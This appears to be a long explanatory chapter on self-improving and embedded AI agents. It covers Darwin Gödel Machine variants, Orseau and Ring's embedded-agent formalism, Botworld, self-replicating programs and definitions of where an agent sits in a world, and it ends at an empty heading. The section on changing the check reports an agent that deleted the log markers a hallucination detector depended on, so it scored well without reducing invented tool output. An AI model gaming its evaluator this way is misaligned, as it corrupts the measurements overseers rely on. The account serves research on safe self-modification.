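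The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead of a single one. It starts with one simple programming agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent gets a proposal for a new feature, based on the logs of its own test results, and edits a copy of its code accordingly.
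3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent that ruins its own abilities has no descendants, but the rest of the archive survives. Some useful changes lower the score at first. In one run, the best agent descended from two versions that scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56.

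After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new agents could view and edit parts of a file instead of replacing all of it. They also made several attempts at a task and used a second model call to choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues moved the agent evolved on SWE-bench to Polyglot without further changes, it scored 28.9%, so most of the improvement was not specific to the first test. When the original agent made all the edits instead, progress soon tapered off.

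### Later systems

An agent that scores well may still produce weak descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) rates an agent partly by how its descendants perform. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and each of its two children solves 8, while B solves 10 and each of its two children solves 14. A has the better score, but A's family has solved 28 of 60 tasks and B's has solved 38, so the system is more likely to choose B as the next parent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this family measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The real system can only estimate this value from the tests it has run.

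*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt. This system may also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. Suppose one task depends on parts 1 to 5 of the scaffold and another on parts 4 to 8. If a single fault caused the agent to fail both, the fault must be in part 4 or 5, so a random guess is right half the time instead of one time in five. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

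The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure, written by people specifically for programming, to turn test results into a proposed feature. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) puts that procedure into the code that the agent can edit. Over many rounds, the agents added a record of past scores and a written memory of what had worked. One entry records that a correction went too far and left the agent accepting 94% of the research papers it was supposed to judge.

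To test whether the agents had become better at making improvements, the researchers moved them from judging papers and designing rewards for robots to marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the editing procedure held fixed, their marking score rose from 0 to 0.63 over 50 rounds. Transferring only the editing procedure gave almost the same gain, 0.62, while transferring only the part that does the tasks gave 0.10. This is good evidence that the procedure had improved. However, when the researchers let both the transferred agents and agents that started from scratch keep rewriting the procedure for 200 rounds, the transferred agents reached 0.64 and the others reached 0.61, a difference that is not statistically significant.

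| System | What it could edit | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | scaffold | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| | | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | scaffold and the procedure that proposes changes | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| | | judging papers | 0% | 71.0% |
| | | rewards for robots | 0.060 | 0.372 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | scaffold | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

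The systems did not all use the same language models, so the table is not a ranking. The first agent's zero for judging papers is also misleading, because the agent's only mistake was not giving its answers in the required format.

### When the system changes the check

In the main experiments with all three systems, the agents could not edit the tests or the rule for choosing parents. None of the agents had to be realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because an outside process decided which changes to keep. That process accepts changes that score well, whether or not they are improvements.

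Self-modification went wrong in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Language models sometimes invent the output of a tool they never ran, for example by reporting that tests have passed. The researchers asked the system to reduce this, and measured it with a detector that relied on special markers in the agent's log. One agent scored well by removing the code that wrote the markers, so the detector could no longer find invented output. Although the agent could not edit the detector, it could change the log the detector read, which gave it something very like a delusion box.

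The hyperagent experiments kept the final test tasks away from the agents so that they could not simply learn the answers. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can still game its training scores. They kept the evaluation fixed partly for safety, though they have begun to let agents edit the rule for choosing parents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such a system a part it cannot modify, to evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. The markers show that this protection would have to cover everything that part reads.

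## When the environment computes the agent

In the last few models, the environment could read, forge or delete an agent's code, but a separate device of unlimited speed still ran whatever code was left. Real agents run on hardware that is part of the world, so a bigger program takes up more of the world's memory and time, and a magnet near the processor can change what a program does without changing its code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves the device into the environment in three steps, the first of which still keeps the agent outside the environment.

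### A bounded agent that chooses its next program

The starting point combines two older ideas. Shane Legg proposed scoring a policy by its expected reward under the universal prior, which gives AIXI the highest score. But a machine that tried to follow AIXI's rule would compute forever and never act. Under Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, the goal is instead to find the best program for a particular computer. The program runs for a fixed time in each cycle, such as a hundredth of a second, and resumes in the next cycle from where it stopped. If it hasn't produced an action by then, the computer outputs a default action.

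Orseau and Ring give their first agent $\tilde t$ computing steps per cycle and $\tilde l$ bits of memory, which have to hold both its program and its data. In cycle $t$, its policy $\pi_t$ puts out an action $a_t$ and also the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will run in the next cycle. The new policy may be the old one with the latest observation written into it, which is how this agent remembers anything. The value of a policy after history $h_{<t}$ is

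$$V(\pi_t, h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a_t, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\big[\gamma_t\, u(h_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h_{1:t})\big]$$

The first sum averages over the policy's possible outputs, and the second over the environment's possible responses. Here $\rho$ is the designers' model of the environment, the utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of cycle $t$. The weights sum to 1.

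The best agent is the initial policy with the highest value. Only finitely many programs fit in $\tilde l$ bits, so the best one is a program that an ordinary computer could run. However, the definition is uncomputable, so it can't be used to find that program.

### A space-embedded agent

In the second step, the agent's code and memory become part of the environment. Suppose machine C's program proposes to replace the instruction in cell 1 with "copy cell 4 into cell 5", and a magnet garbles the new instruction before the next cycle. The proposed code is $\pi'_{t+1}$, but the code that runs is $\pi_{t+1}$, which is whatever the cells hold afterwards. For this step, Orseau and Ring drop the limits on time and memory and assume that an oracle outside the environment runs the code instantly.

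Observations are now redundant because the environment can write a reading straight into the agent's next program, much as C's sensor writes in cell 4. Actions are redundant too, because the environment can read anything it needs from the program the agent proposes. The agent now only has to propose a program, and the environment only has to return one, which may be different.

A space-embedded agent can in principle predict changes to its own code, for example that its owners will install faster software or new sensors next year. Neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can represent this possibility. A Gödel machine could let outsiders submit new code with a proof that it is an improvement, but that would cover only changes the machine has approved.

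When the environment can read the agent's code, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent $\pi$ that seeks rewards, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives $\pi$ a reward of 0 in every cycle and every other agent a reward of 1. The environment only has to contain a copy of $\pi$'s program and compare it with the agent's program.

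A dualist environment could not impose this penalty, because it receives only actions and must treat programs that behave alike the same way. Here, adding one idle instruction to $\pi$ would escape the penalty. That also suggests the result is less damaging than it sounds. The hostile environment has to include a description of the agent it penalizes, so a simplicity prior gives it little weight if that agent is complicated, and an agent can do badly there and still have the best average. The result does rule out an agent that is best in every environment.

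### The space-time-embedded agent

The oracle goes in the third step. The environment now computes the agent's proposal as well as its own response, and Orseau and Ring merge the two into a single transition from one state of the agent to the next. The definition becomes

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

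The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi_1$ is the initial program, and $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's part of the environment contains at step $t$, including its data.
- $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of these contents before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including step $t$.
- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment produces $\pi_t$ after that sequence.
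- $u$ and $\gamma_t$ are the utility and the weight of step $t$, as before.
- $\Pi$ is the set of all programs, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of those no longer than $\tilde l$ bits.

AIXI's rule picks the best action at every future step, whereas this definition contains only the choice of $\pi_1$, and the environment determines everything after that.

It also has only one explicit limit, $\tilde l$, the number of bits the programmers are willing to write for the initial program. Without this limit, the best initial program may be infinitely long if the designers know nothing about the environment, since a longer program can always prepare for more possibilities. After the first step, the program can grow or shrink by as much as the environment allows. No time limit is necessary, because the environment determines how much computing gets done. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that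 a finite environment would make even the length limit unnecessary.

| | Bounded agent | Space-embedded agent | Space-time-embedded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs the program | a separate computer | a separate oracle | the environment |
| What settles the next program | the agent | the environment, after the agent's proposal | the environment |
| Explicit limits | time per cycle and memory | none | length of the initial program |

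Suppose there are two candidates for C's initial program. A cautious one keeps the motor's magnet away from the tape, and stays intact at each later step with probability 0.9. A careless one stays intact with probability 0.5. Utility is 1 while the program is intact and 0 afterwards, a damaged program never recovers, and step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. A program that survives each step with probability $p$ is then worth

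$$\frac12 + \frac{p}{4} + \frac{p^2}{8} + \cdots = \frac{1}{2-p}$$

This is about 0.909 for the cautious program and 0.667 for the careless one, so the designers should install the cautious one. The paper's $V(\pi_1)$, taken literally, starts at step 2 and gives 0.409 and 0.167. The missing first term is ½ for both programs, because both start intact, so the ranking is the same.

Since the environment runs the agent's program, $\rho$ also covers the side effects of computing. In the game with the heat-detecting partner, a program that calculated less would have a higher value.

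### A tape among other tapes, and a heart made of cells

Orseau and Ring describe such an agent in two ways. In one, the environment is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other working tape, with no special interface and no outside computer. The agent is therefore part of the environment's internal state, and adding another agent requires only another tape.

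The other picture uses the Game of Life, a grid on which every cell is either live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The initial program is a square of cells set by the designers, for example 10 by 10 when $\tilde l = 100$. The cells around it may start in any state. Some small pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its shape. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy the heart.

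Orseau and Ring describe the best initial square as the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average. With discounting, that square may not have the highest value. A heart that survives each step with probability 0.8 lasts 5 steps on average and has a value of 0.833 under the weights used above, while one that is certain to last exactly 3 steps has a value of 0.875.

The utility function and the discount are part of the definition that ranks the initial squares. They do not have to appear in the agent, and the winning square need not represent a goal. Orseau and Ring expect that an agent with a large enough square may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways. But if gliders are the only danger, the winner might be a ring of patterns that absorb them, which few people would call intelligent.

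The agent also doesn't have to stay where it started. The heart may drift away from the original cells, and after a few steps the agent may have no clear border. Orseau and Ring say that we can treat $\pi_t$ for later steps as the utility function's window onto the environment. The window can cover the whole grid, for instance if utility depends on the total number of live cells, but the designers still control only the first $\tilde l$ bits.

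### Choosing the program from outside

An embedded agent changes the world when it tries to calculate the consequences of its actions, so the calculation should include itself. This kind of self-reference led to spurious proofs and to the difficulties with self-trust that Fallenstein and Soares found for agents in this model.

Orseau and Ring's definition works without solving this problem. It assigns each initial program of up to $\tilde l$ bits a value based on what would happen if the environment started with that program in place, and selects the program with the highest value. The selected program may reason about itself a great deal or not at all. A program whose reasoning about itself wastes time or leads it to take the five-dollar bill gets a lower value than one that avoids these mistakes, so it isn't selected.

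This works because whoever ranks the programs stands outside the environment, like the observer whose prediction no counterpredictive device can defeat. Orseau and Ring point out that real programmers are part of the environment, so their choice of $\pi_1$ also follows from the environment's initial conditions. If they tried to carry out the ranking exactly, their calculation would take place in the world it was about. The definition specifies the best program and spares the agent this problem, but the people looking for that program still face it.

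### Whether the model assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they are "not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence". The example with the two programs supports their doubt. The equation ranks the cautious program higher only because someone supplied the survival probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and the whole difficulty of building an agent for a real room is in finding those numbers.

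*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls the framework elegant but makes the same point about $\rho$. AIXI has a rule for deriving its predictions from its observations, but this framework makes observations part of the program and doesn't specify how to calculate the probabilities.

Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$", by which they mean the universe we live in. They could say only a few things about it, such as that it allows intelligent patterns to last, partly because skulls protect brains. They also accept that their model may be worse than Russell's for building a system for a narrow task, since it hides the agent's actions and makes them harder to reason about. They defend it as a more accurate statement of what people who want to build general intelligence are trying to achieve. That defence seems fair, but an accurate statement of a goal doesn't yield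 predictions about agents, and later work has had to add assumptions to get some.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes a self-modelling agent that calculates how much utility followed each of its past actions. It learns a model that predicts these values, then takes the action the model rates highest. The agent never simulates its own future, so it doesn't need to know what it will become. If adding processors has led to better results, the model can learn this. The book compares this to chess programs, whose ratings rise with search depth regularly enough to estimate an improved program's strength before anyone builds it. Like AIXI, however, the agent cannot learn from an action that destroys it.

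Lewandowski and colleagues instead add the assumption that the environment is local, as the Game of Life is, so a cell's next state depends only on the cells near it. The next state of a 10 by 10 square depends on the square and the 44 cells around it. Its state after 20 steps depends on a 50 by 50 square, so a glider that starts outside that larger square cannot affect the heart within those 20 steps. They prove that if the cells that can influence an agent's internal state over some number of steps are exactly its input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary policy with a memory, acting on an environment it only partly observes. The standard picture of agent and environment can therefore hold inside a world that computes both, as long as the rest of that world affects the agent only through its inputs.

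They also define a goal for such agents, called interactivity. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past. Because its memory is finite, it has to keep learning to maintain a high score. In their experiments, deep nonlinear neural networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as their size increased.

### Botworld

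Another way to deal with an unknown $\rho$ is to build a small world whose rules are known. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein did this in 2014 with Botworld. MIRI's *New Report* describes it as a toy version of the kind of universe that Orseau and Ring's model and similar theories are about.

Botworld is a grid of squares and walls. As in the Game of Life, the next state of a square depends on the square and its eight neighbours, but one square can contain several robots and a pile of items. A robot consists of a frame, a processor, a set of memory registers and whatever it is carrying. Soares (2014), in *Illiterate Botworld*, gives the complete source code, in which each step runs as follows:

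1. The world reads a command from register 2 of every robot.
2. It carries out the commands and settles any conflicts, such as two robots reaching for the same item.
3. It writes an account of what happened in each robot's register 1.
4. It runs the program in register 0 for as many instructions as the robot's processor allows. The program should leave the next command in register 2.

The seven commands are move, lift, drop, inspect, destroy, build and pass. The programs use only four instructions, which empty a register, join the contents of two registers, split them again, or copy a register if another one is empty.

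Self-modification is routine here because the machine removes each instruction from register 0 as it carries it out. A robot that is meant to keep acting therefore has to store a copy of its program in another register and write it back into register 0. An invalid instruction wipes the robot's whole memory.

Robots can also access one another's machines. The inspect command copies the target's processor speed and memory into the inspector's input register, cutting off whatever doesn't fit. This allows games like the trader's, which AIXItl could not win.

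Rewriting another robot takes two commands. The attacker first destroys its target, leaving a frame, a processor and empty registers. In a later step, it can build a new robot from these parts with any memory contents, unless another robot tries to take one of the parts at the same time. A robot can escape by moving to another square. It can also carry shields, each of which stops one inspection or attack, but one shield can't protect it from two attackers at once.

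*Exploring Botworld* describes two simple games that use these rules. One is a single-step prisoner's dilemma. Two robots each start in their own player's home square, holding an item worth \$1 to that player and \$2 to the other player. Each robot chooses whether to walk into the other's square. At the end, each player adds up the value of the items held by robots in their home square. If both robots walk, each player gets \$2. If both stay, each gets \$1. If only one walks, its player gets nothing and the other player gets \$3.

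The second game is a stag hunt. Two robots each have time for one attack before they must return home. A "hare" has no shield and carries one item of low value. The "stag" carries two valuable items and one shield, so the robots get the items only if both attack at the same time.

Botworld fits the third of Orseau and Ring's models fairly well. The world runs every program and sets its speed, and a robot that finds a faster processor can build a successor around it. But the registers are cruder than C's tape, because nothing in Botworld can flip a single bit of another robot's memory, as a magnet can. According to *Exploring Botworld*, the project aimed to find the simplest scenarios where a theory of agents runs into trouble, usually with complex agents in simple games, so it wasn't meant to measure how well any kind of agent does.

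*Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* describes Botworld as useful but rather complex, and the Game of Life as too verbose for writing such dilemmas by hand. A third candidate is Core War, in which assembly language programs compete for shared memory. The programs have no input or output, and an opponent can overwrite any of their instructions.

### Programs that arise on a shared tape

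People write the programs for Core War and for Botworld's robots, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts with random ones. Its "soup" contains 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every epoch, the system picks random pairs, joins each pair into a 128-byte tape, and runs it from the first byte. It then cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup. Code and data share the tape, so a program can overwrite itself, its partner or both. The system sets no goal and has no rule that keeps some programs and discards others.

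The language, BFF, has ten instructions. They move two heads along the tape, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one head to the other, and mark the start and end of a loop. The other 246 possible bytes do nothing. A run stops after 8,192 characters, or sooner if a loop is missing its start or end.

In many soups, a program eventually appears that copies itself over its partner. One such program uses a short loop that moves the write head one place left, copies a byte, and moves the read head one place right. This writes the copy backwards, but the program is a palindrome, so the copy still works. Each copy can overwrite other programs.

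To detect a takeover, the researchers compressed the soup. Random bytes hardly compress at all, while thousands of copies of one program shrink to very little. They did 1,000 runs of each kind:

| Start of the run | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| random programs, 0.024% mutation rate | 16,000 | 40% |
| random programs, no mutation, fixed pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| random programs | 128 | 0.3% |
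| random programs and one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |

The last two rows come close to evaluating an initial program in the way Orseau and Ring propose. The designers choose 64 bytes, put them in the environment, and let it compute the rest. If utility is 1 when replicators have taken over at epoch 128, and that epoch has all the weight, the handwritten replicator is worth about 0.22, compared with about 0.003 for leaving the soup as it is. This world can be run 1,000 times, so nobody had to solve an equation for $\rho$. Finding the best 64 bytes by trial alone would still be hopeless, because there are about $10^{154}$ possibilities.

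These replicators are agents only in a weak sense. Nothing in them compares one option with another, so by Drescher's standard they don't make choices. But they persist as patterns in a world that runs them and can destroy them, like the heart in the Game of Life, and no programmer selected them.

Replicators also arose in other settings. They spread in a visible wave across a grid of 32,400 programs that could interact only with others up to two places away. In a version of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators arose in almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. Another experiment used a single tape of 65,536 bytes instead of separate programs, and eight processes ran code from random starting points on it. Replicators that could fill the tape usually appeared after about 180 billion instructions. With the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor, several generations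 of replicators took over in turn, and ones that used the processor's block-copy instructions usually replaced those that copied through its stack.

The exception was SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. No replicators arose in it, even after billions of runs, although a handwritten one quickly filled the soup. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. The first replicators in the other languages were much shorter, and the researchers suspect that length explains in large part why none arose in SUBLEQ.

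From the runs without mutation, they concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. A later paper by some of the same researchers revises this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test for single replicators, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. The test runs a program next to random bytes, runs the result next to new random bytes, and continues for five generations in nine separate lines. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes come through reliably. They then compared the soup with a process that just draws programs at random:

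| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| random bytes, as often as the soup writes them before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| the same, with the byte 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

Interaction finds replicators about six times as fast as blind guessing, but more slowly than guessing with the right mixture of bytes. The last mixture has an advantage because the researchers knew that a byte of 64 makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one program apart. The mixture above it requires only a list of which bytes are instructions, and it still finds replicators about eleven times as fast as the soup. Even a process that used the last mixture but changed one byte in 200 at a time needed only 1.9 million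 programs.

Interaction affects whether replicators take over the soup once they appear. Knierim and colleagues cancelled every interaction that combined copied pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under the tighter limits, but they no longer took over. Random drawing cannot produce a takeover either, because each program is drawn separately and a replicator has no neighbour to overwrite.

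## Finding the agent within the computation of the world

Someone who knew all the rules of a world and the contents of every cell in it would still have to work out which cells made up the agent. An embedded agent has the same task, but from inside the world. It has a model of the world, but it cannot tell what its choices affect unless it can find itself in that model.

### One Turing machine inside another

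Suppose we describe the agent as a Turing machine $A$ and the world model as a Turing machine $M$. Whether $M$ contains $A$ is then a mathematical question about their state diagrams. A state diagram has a dot for each internal state and an arrow for each rule, labelled with the symbol scanned, the symbol written and how the head moves.

A machine that copies the bit in one cell into the cell on its right will do as the agent:

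| State | Scans | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | right | carry 0 |
| start | 1 | 1 | right | carry 1 |
| carry 0 | either | 0 | left | done |
| carry 1 | either | 1 | left | done |

A good definition of "contains" should allow the agent to stop running, for instance because it has dropped an anvil on itself. It should also treat the agent as running alongside the rest of the world, which doesn't pause while the agent decides and can interrupt it halfway through a calculation.

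A simulation embedding is a relation $R$ that pairs states of $A$ with states of $M$. The initial state of $A$ needs a partner, and every arrow in $A$ needs a matching arrow in $M$:

$$(p,q)\in R \ \text{ and } \ p\xrightarrow{\alpha}p' \;\Rightarrow\; q\xrightarrow{\alpha}q' \ \text{ for some } q' \text{ with } (p',q')\in R$$

Here $\alpha$ is the label. If $M$ contains the copying machine in this sense, $M$ can do anything before "start" and after "done", and it can run the copier once or many times, so the agent can stop. But $M$ cannot take a step of its own between "start" and "done", so the world pauses while the agent runs and cannot interrupt it.

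A weak simulation embedding lets $M$ make a detour after each matching step:

$$(p,q)\in R \ \text{ and } \ p\xrightarrow{\alpha}p' \;\Rightarrow\; q\xrightarrow{\alpha}q'\rightarrow q'' \ \text{ for some } q', q'' \text{ with } (p',q'')\in R$$

The unlabelled arrow stands for any path through $M$'s diagram. For example, $M$ could take the copier's first step, update the lamp, and then return to write the copy. The path only has to exist, so $M$ may also have a branch on which it never returns.

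Both kinds of embedding are easy to find. A program can list every pair of states, then keep removing pairs that break the rule until no remaining pair breaks it. The copier has four states, so a world with 100 states gives only 400 pairs.

But the weak definition is too generous. With two symbols and three possible moves (left, right or stay), a state has six possible responses to a 0 and six to a 1, which makes only 36 kinds of state. If a world machine $M$ has at least one state of each kind and a path from every state to every other, it weakly embeds every agent that uses the same two symbols, because after each matching step some path leads to a match for the next one. But $M$ need not follow that path when it runs on a real tape.

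Ignoring the tape causes a second problem. A universal machine has the same state diagram whatever program it runs, so if the agent is a program on the world's tape, as machine C's program is, its rules don't appear in the diagram.

Both definitions also depend on how the agent is written. A copier that first set the second cell to 0 and then corrected it would do the same job with different labels. One could instead accept an embedding of any machine that computes the same function as $A$, but no general method can check whether two machines compute the same function, even if both always halt. For any program $P$, we can build a machine that runs $P$ for $n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the machine's input, then copies the first bit if $P$ is still running and writes the opposite bit if $P$ has stopped. This machine always halts, and it computes the same function as the copier exactly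 when $P$ never stops, so a method that could compare the two machines would solve the halting problem.

| Requirement | Simulation embedding | Weak embedding | Weak embedding of any equivalent machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent can stop | yes | yes | yes |
| it runs alongside the world | no | yes | yes |
| the world can interrupt it | no | yes | yes |
| a program can find it | yes | yes | no |
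| only what it computes matters | no | no | yes |

### A patch of cells and its border

Lewandowski and colleagues look for the agent in the cells of the world instead of in its rules. Their embedded automaton consists of input cells $X$, output cells $Y$ and internal cells $\Theta$, with two rules that the world carries out:

$$\theta' = u(x;\theta), \qquad y = \pi(x;\theta)$$

The first rule updates the internal state $\theta$ after the input $x$, and the second produces the output $y$. In a learning agent, $\theta$ would hold what the agent has learned and $u$ would be its learning rule. The border is in the right place if, over some number of steps, the outside cells that can influence $\Theta$ are exactly the input cells, which is the condition in their theorem about policies with a memory.

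The condition does not fully settle what counts as an agent. In the Game of Life, a 10 by 10 patch of dead cells meets it for one step if we call the 44 surrounding cells its inputs and some of its own cells its outputs. A glider that destroys the patch also counts as an observation, because it enters through the input cells. And because the automaton is defined on fixed cells, a pattern that drifts across the grid moves out of its own automaton.

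Some recent work accepts that the border between agent and environment is a choice. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the two as interacting subsystems that an observer picks out. The border is part of the experiment's description, like the scale of observation, and calling one side an agent does not reveal where the border is.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to a common way of separating agent from environment, which models both as Moore machines, whose output depends only on their internal state. This makes the two interchangeable. The room receives motor movements and puts out lamp signals, so by this description it is as much an agent as C is. The paper instead treats the body and the environment as one lower-level system, and places the border between that level and a higher one within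 the agent system, where the agent has its own dynamical law. This breaks the symmetry, but someone still has to identify the higher level.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) splits the question of whether something is an agent into two. The first is whether a part of the world is stable enough to have an inside, an outside and a set of possible actions. The second is whether its actions make a difference to what happens outside. The paper measures this difference by channel capacity, the amount of information that a choice of actions can send into the future. If C can run or stop its motor, and the two actions reliably lead to different positions of an arm, the capacity is one bit. If the motor is stuck on, C may appear to act, but its capacity is zero. If a timer switches the motor on and off, an observer could mistake the timer's schedule for a choice, and so mistake the motor for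 an agent.

### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues' goal of interactivity gives a different way to tell a busy patch from a dead one. Let $b$ be the record of an automaton's inputs and outputs. Its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

The first term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future record, and the second is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can read the past. If the future record is all 0s, both terms are small and the difference is close to zero. If the future record is 1,000 random bits unrelated to the past, both terms are about 1,000 and the difference is still close to zero. If it repeats 1,000 random bits that already occurred, the first term is about 1,000 and the second is tiny, so interactivity is high.

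They prove that the greatest interactivity an automaton can reach grows in proportion to its capacity:

$$\alpha C - O(1) < \max \mathbb{I}_T \le C + O(1)$$

$C$ is the capacity, which is limited by the size of the internal state, $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1, and $O(1)$ is a constant. More memory therefore always helps eventually, but memory remains the limit however much is added. An embedded automaton also can't be arbitrarily small, so it can't read the finest details of its world, and it may need several of the world's steps to carry out one of its own.

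Lewandowski and colleagues propose an "interactivity thesis", which they call speculative, that the measure captures the ability to adapt continually. The replay example is a reason to doubt this, because a machine that plays back a long recording scores well without learning anything new.

Interactivity is uncomputable, so their experiments replace program length with prediction error. They use an idealised agent that reads and writes its own border and therefore observes only its own actions. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers. A policy network computes the next action from the last one, and a simple linear predictor learns to predict later actions.

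1. The policy produces ten imagined steps.
2. A frozen copy of the predictor forecasts them, and the researchers record its errors.
3. A second copy forecasts the same steps but keeps learning as it goes.
4. The score is the first copy's squared error minus the second's, and training changes the policy to raise it.

Like the contrary machine, this agent tries to defeat the current predictor, but in a way that the predictor can learn to anticipate. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero.

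The deep linear networks that did better at this produced actions in a slowly changing wave. A linear predictor could follow the wave from moment to moment, but had to keep adjusting. The nonlinear networks, which used standard ReLU units, produced actions with no predictable structure, and their scores collapsed. Making the linear networks deeper helped much more than making them wider, which helped only slightly.

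These results are more about a training method than about embeddedness. The agent ran on ordinary hardware with no environment, rather than inside a simulated world like the Game of Life. The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten imagined steps made them behave like 40-layer networks. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of network.

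### Searching the world for a program

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism starts from the agent's source code. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explains the theory and the problem that motivates it. A dualist agent's hypotheses have to predict its sensor readings, and the laws of physics alone don't do that. The agent also needs bridge rules that translate facts about particles or fields into the readings of one sensor. These rules are very complicated, and they give that sensor a special place in the universe.

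Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. The agent may consider the hypothesis that physics works as usual until every pixel goes black, and then a constant of nature changes. The extra clause might add only 10 bits, because "every pixel is black" is simple to describe in terms of the agent's readings. Under a universal prior, the strange hypothesis starts out about a thousandth as probable as the ordinary one, and no reading before the towel lands can reduce that ratio. The same clause would take far more bits in a description of the whole universe, because it would have to specify one camera among everything else that exists.

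A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, and the agent looks for itself in each one. Each hypothesis jointly describes what happens physically and what every program in some large set would output. The agent can obtain its own program, $G$, by the quine construction. $G$ takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action.

To find out whether a hypothetical world runs $G$ on the input "the lamp is lit", the agent compares the case where $G$ outputs "turn the motor" on that input with the case where it outputs "stop the motor". If the physical world would look the same in both cases, nothing in it depends on $G$'s answer, and the agent has no reason to think that the world runs $G$ on that input. If the two cases would look completely different, the world does run it, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a lit lamp. The test is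 similar to Taylor's conditions for "effectively runs on", which also compare what would happen under different policies.

In between, the two cases may overlap. Suppose an arm moves with probability 0.9 if $G$'s output is "turn" and 0.2 if it is "stop". The overlap is the smaller probability of each outcome, added up:

$$\min(0.9,\,0.2) + \min(0.1,\,0.8) = 0.3$$

The world then runs $G$ on that input with a probability of at least 0.7.

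The comparison requires the agent to represent its uncertainty about $G$'s output with a set of probability distributions, as infra-Bayesianism does. With a single distribution, the test would count nearly every program as running. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy whose worst result over the set is best. Its hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, one can specify the even-numbered bits of a sequence and leave the odd ones open. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and if those probabilities are bad enough, it may never learn the rule for the even ones. Joint AIXI had the same problem with its own actions.

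The number of copies doesn't matter in this theory. Kosoy imagines two servers running the same AI in different rooms, then side by side, and then a single server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. There is no obvious point in this sequence at which two copies become one. For a physicalist agent, a world either runs $G$ on a given history or doesn't, though this may be probabilistic.

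### False memories and simulated worlds

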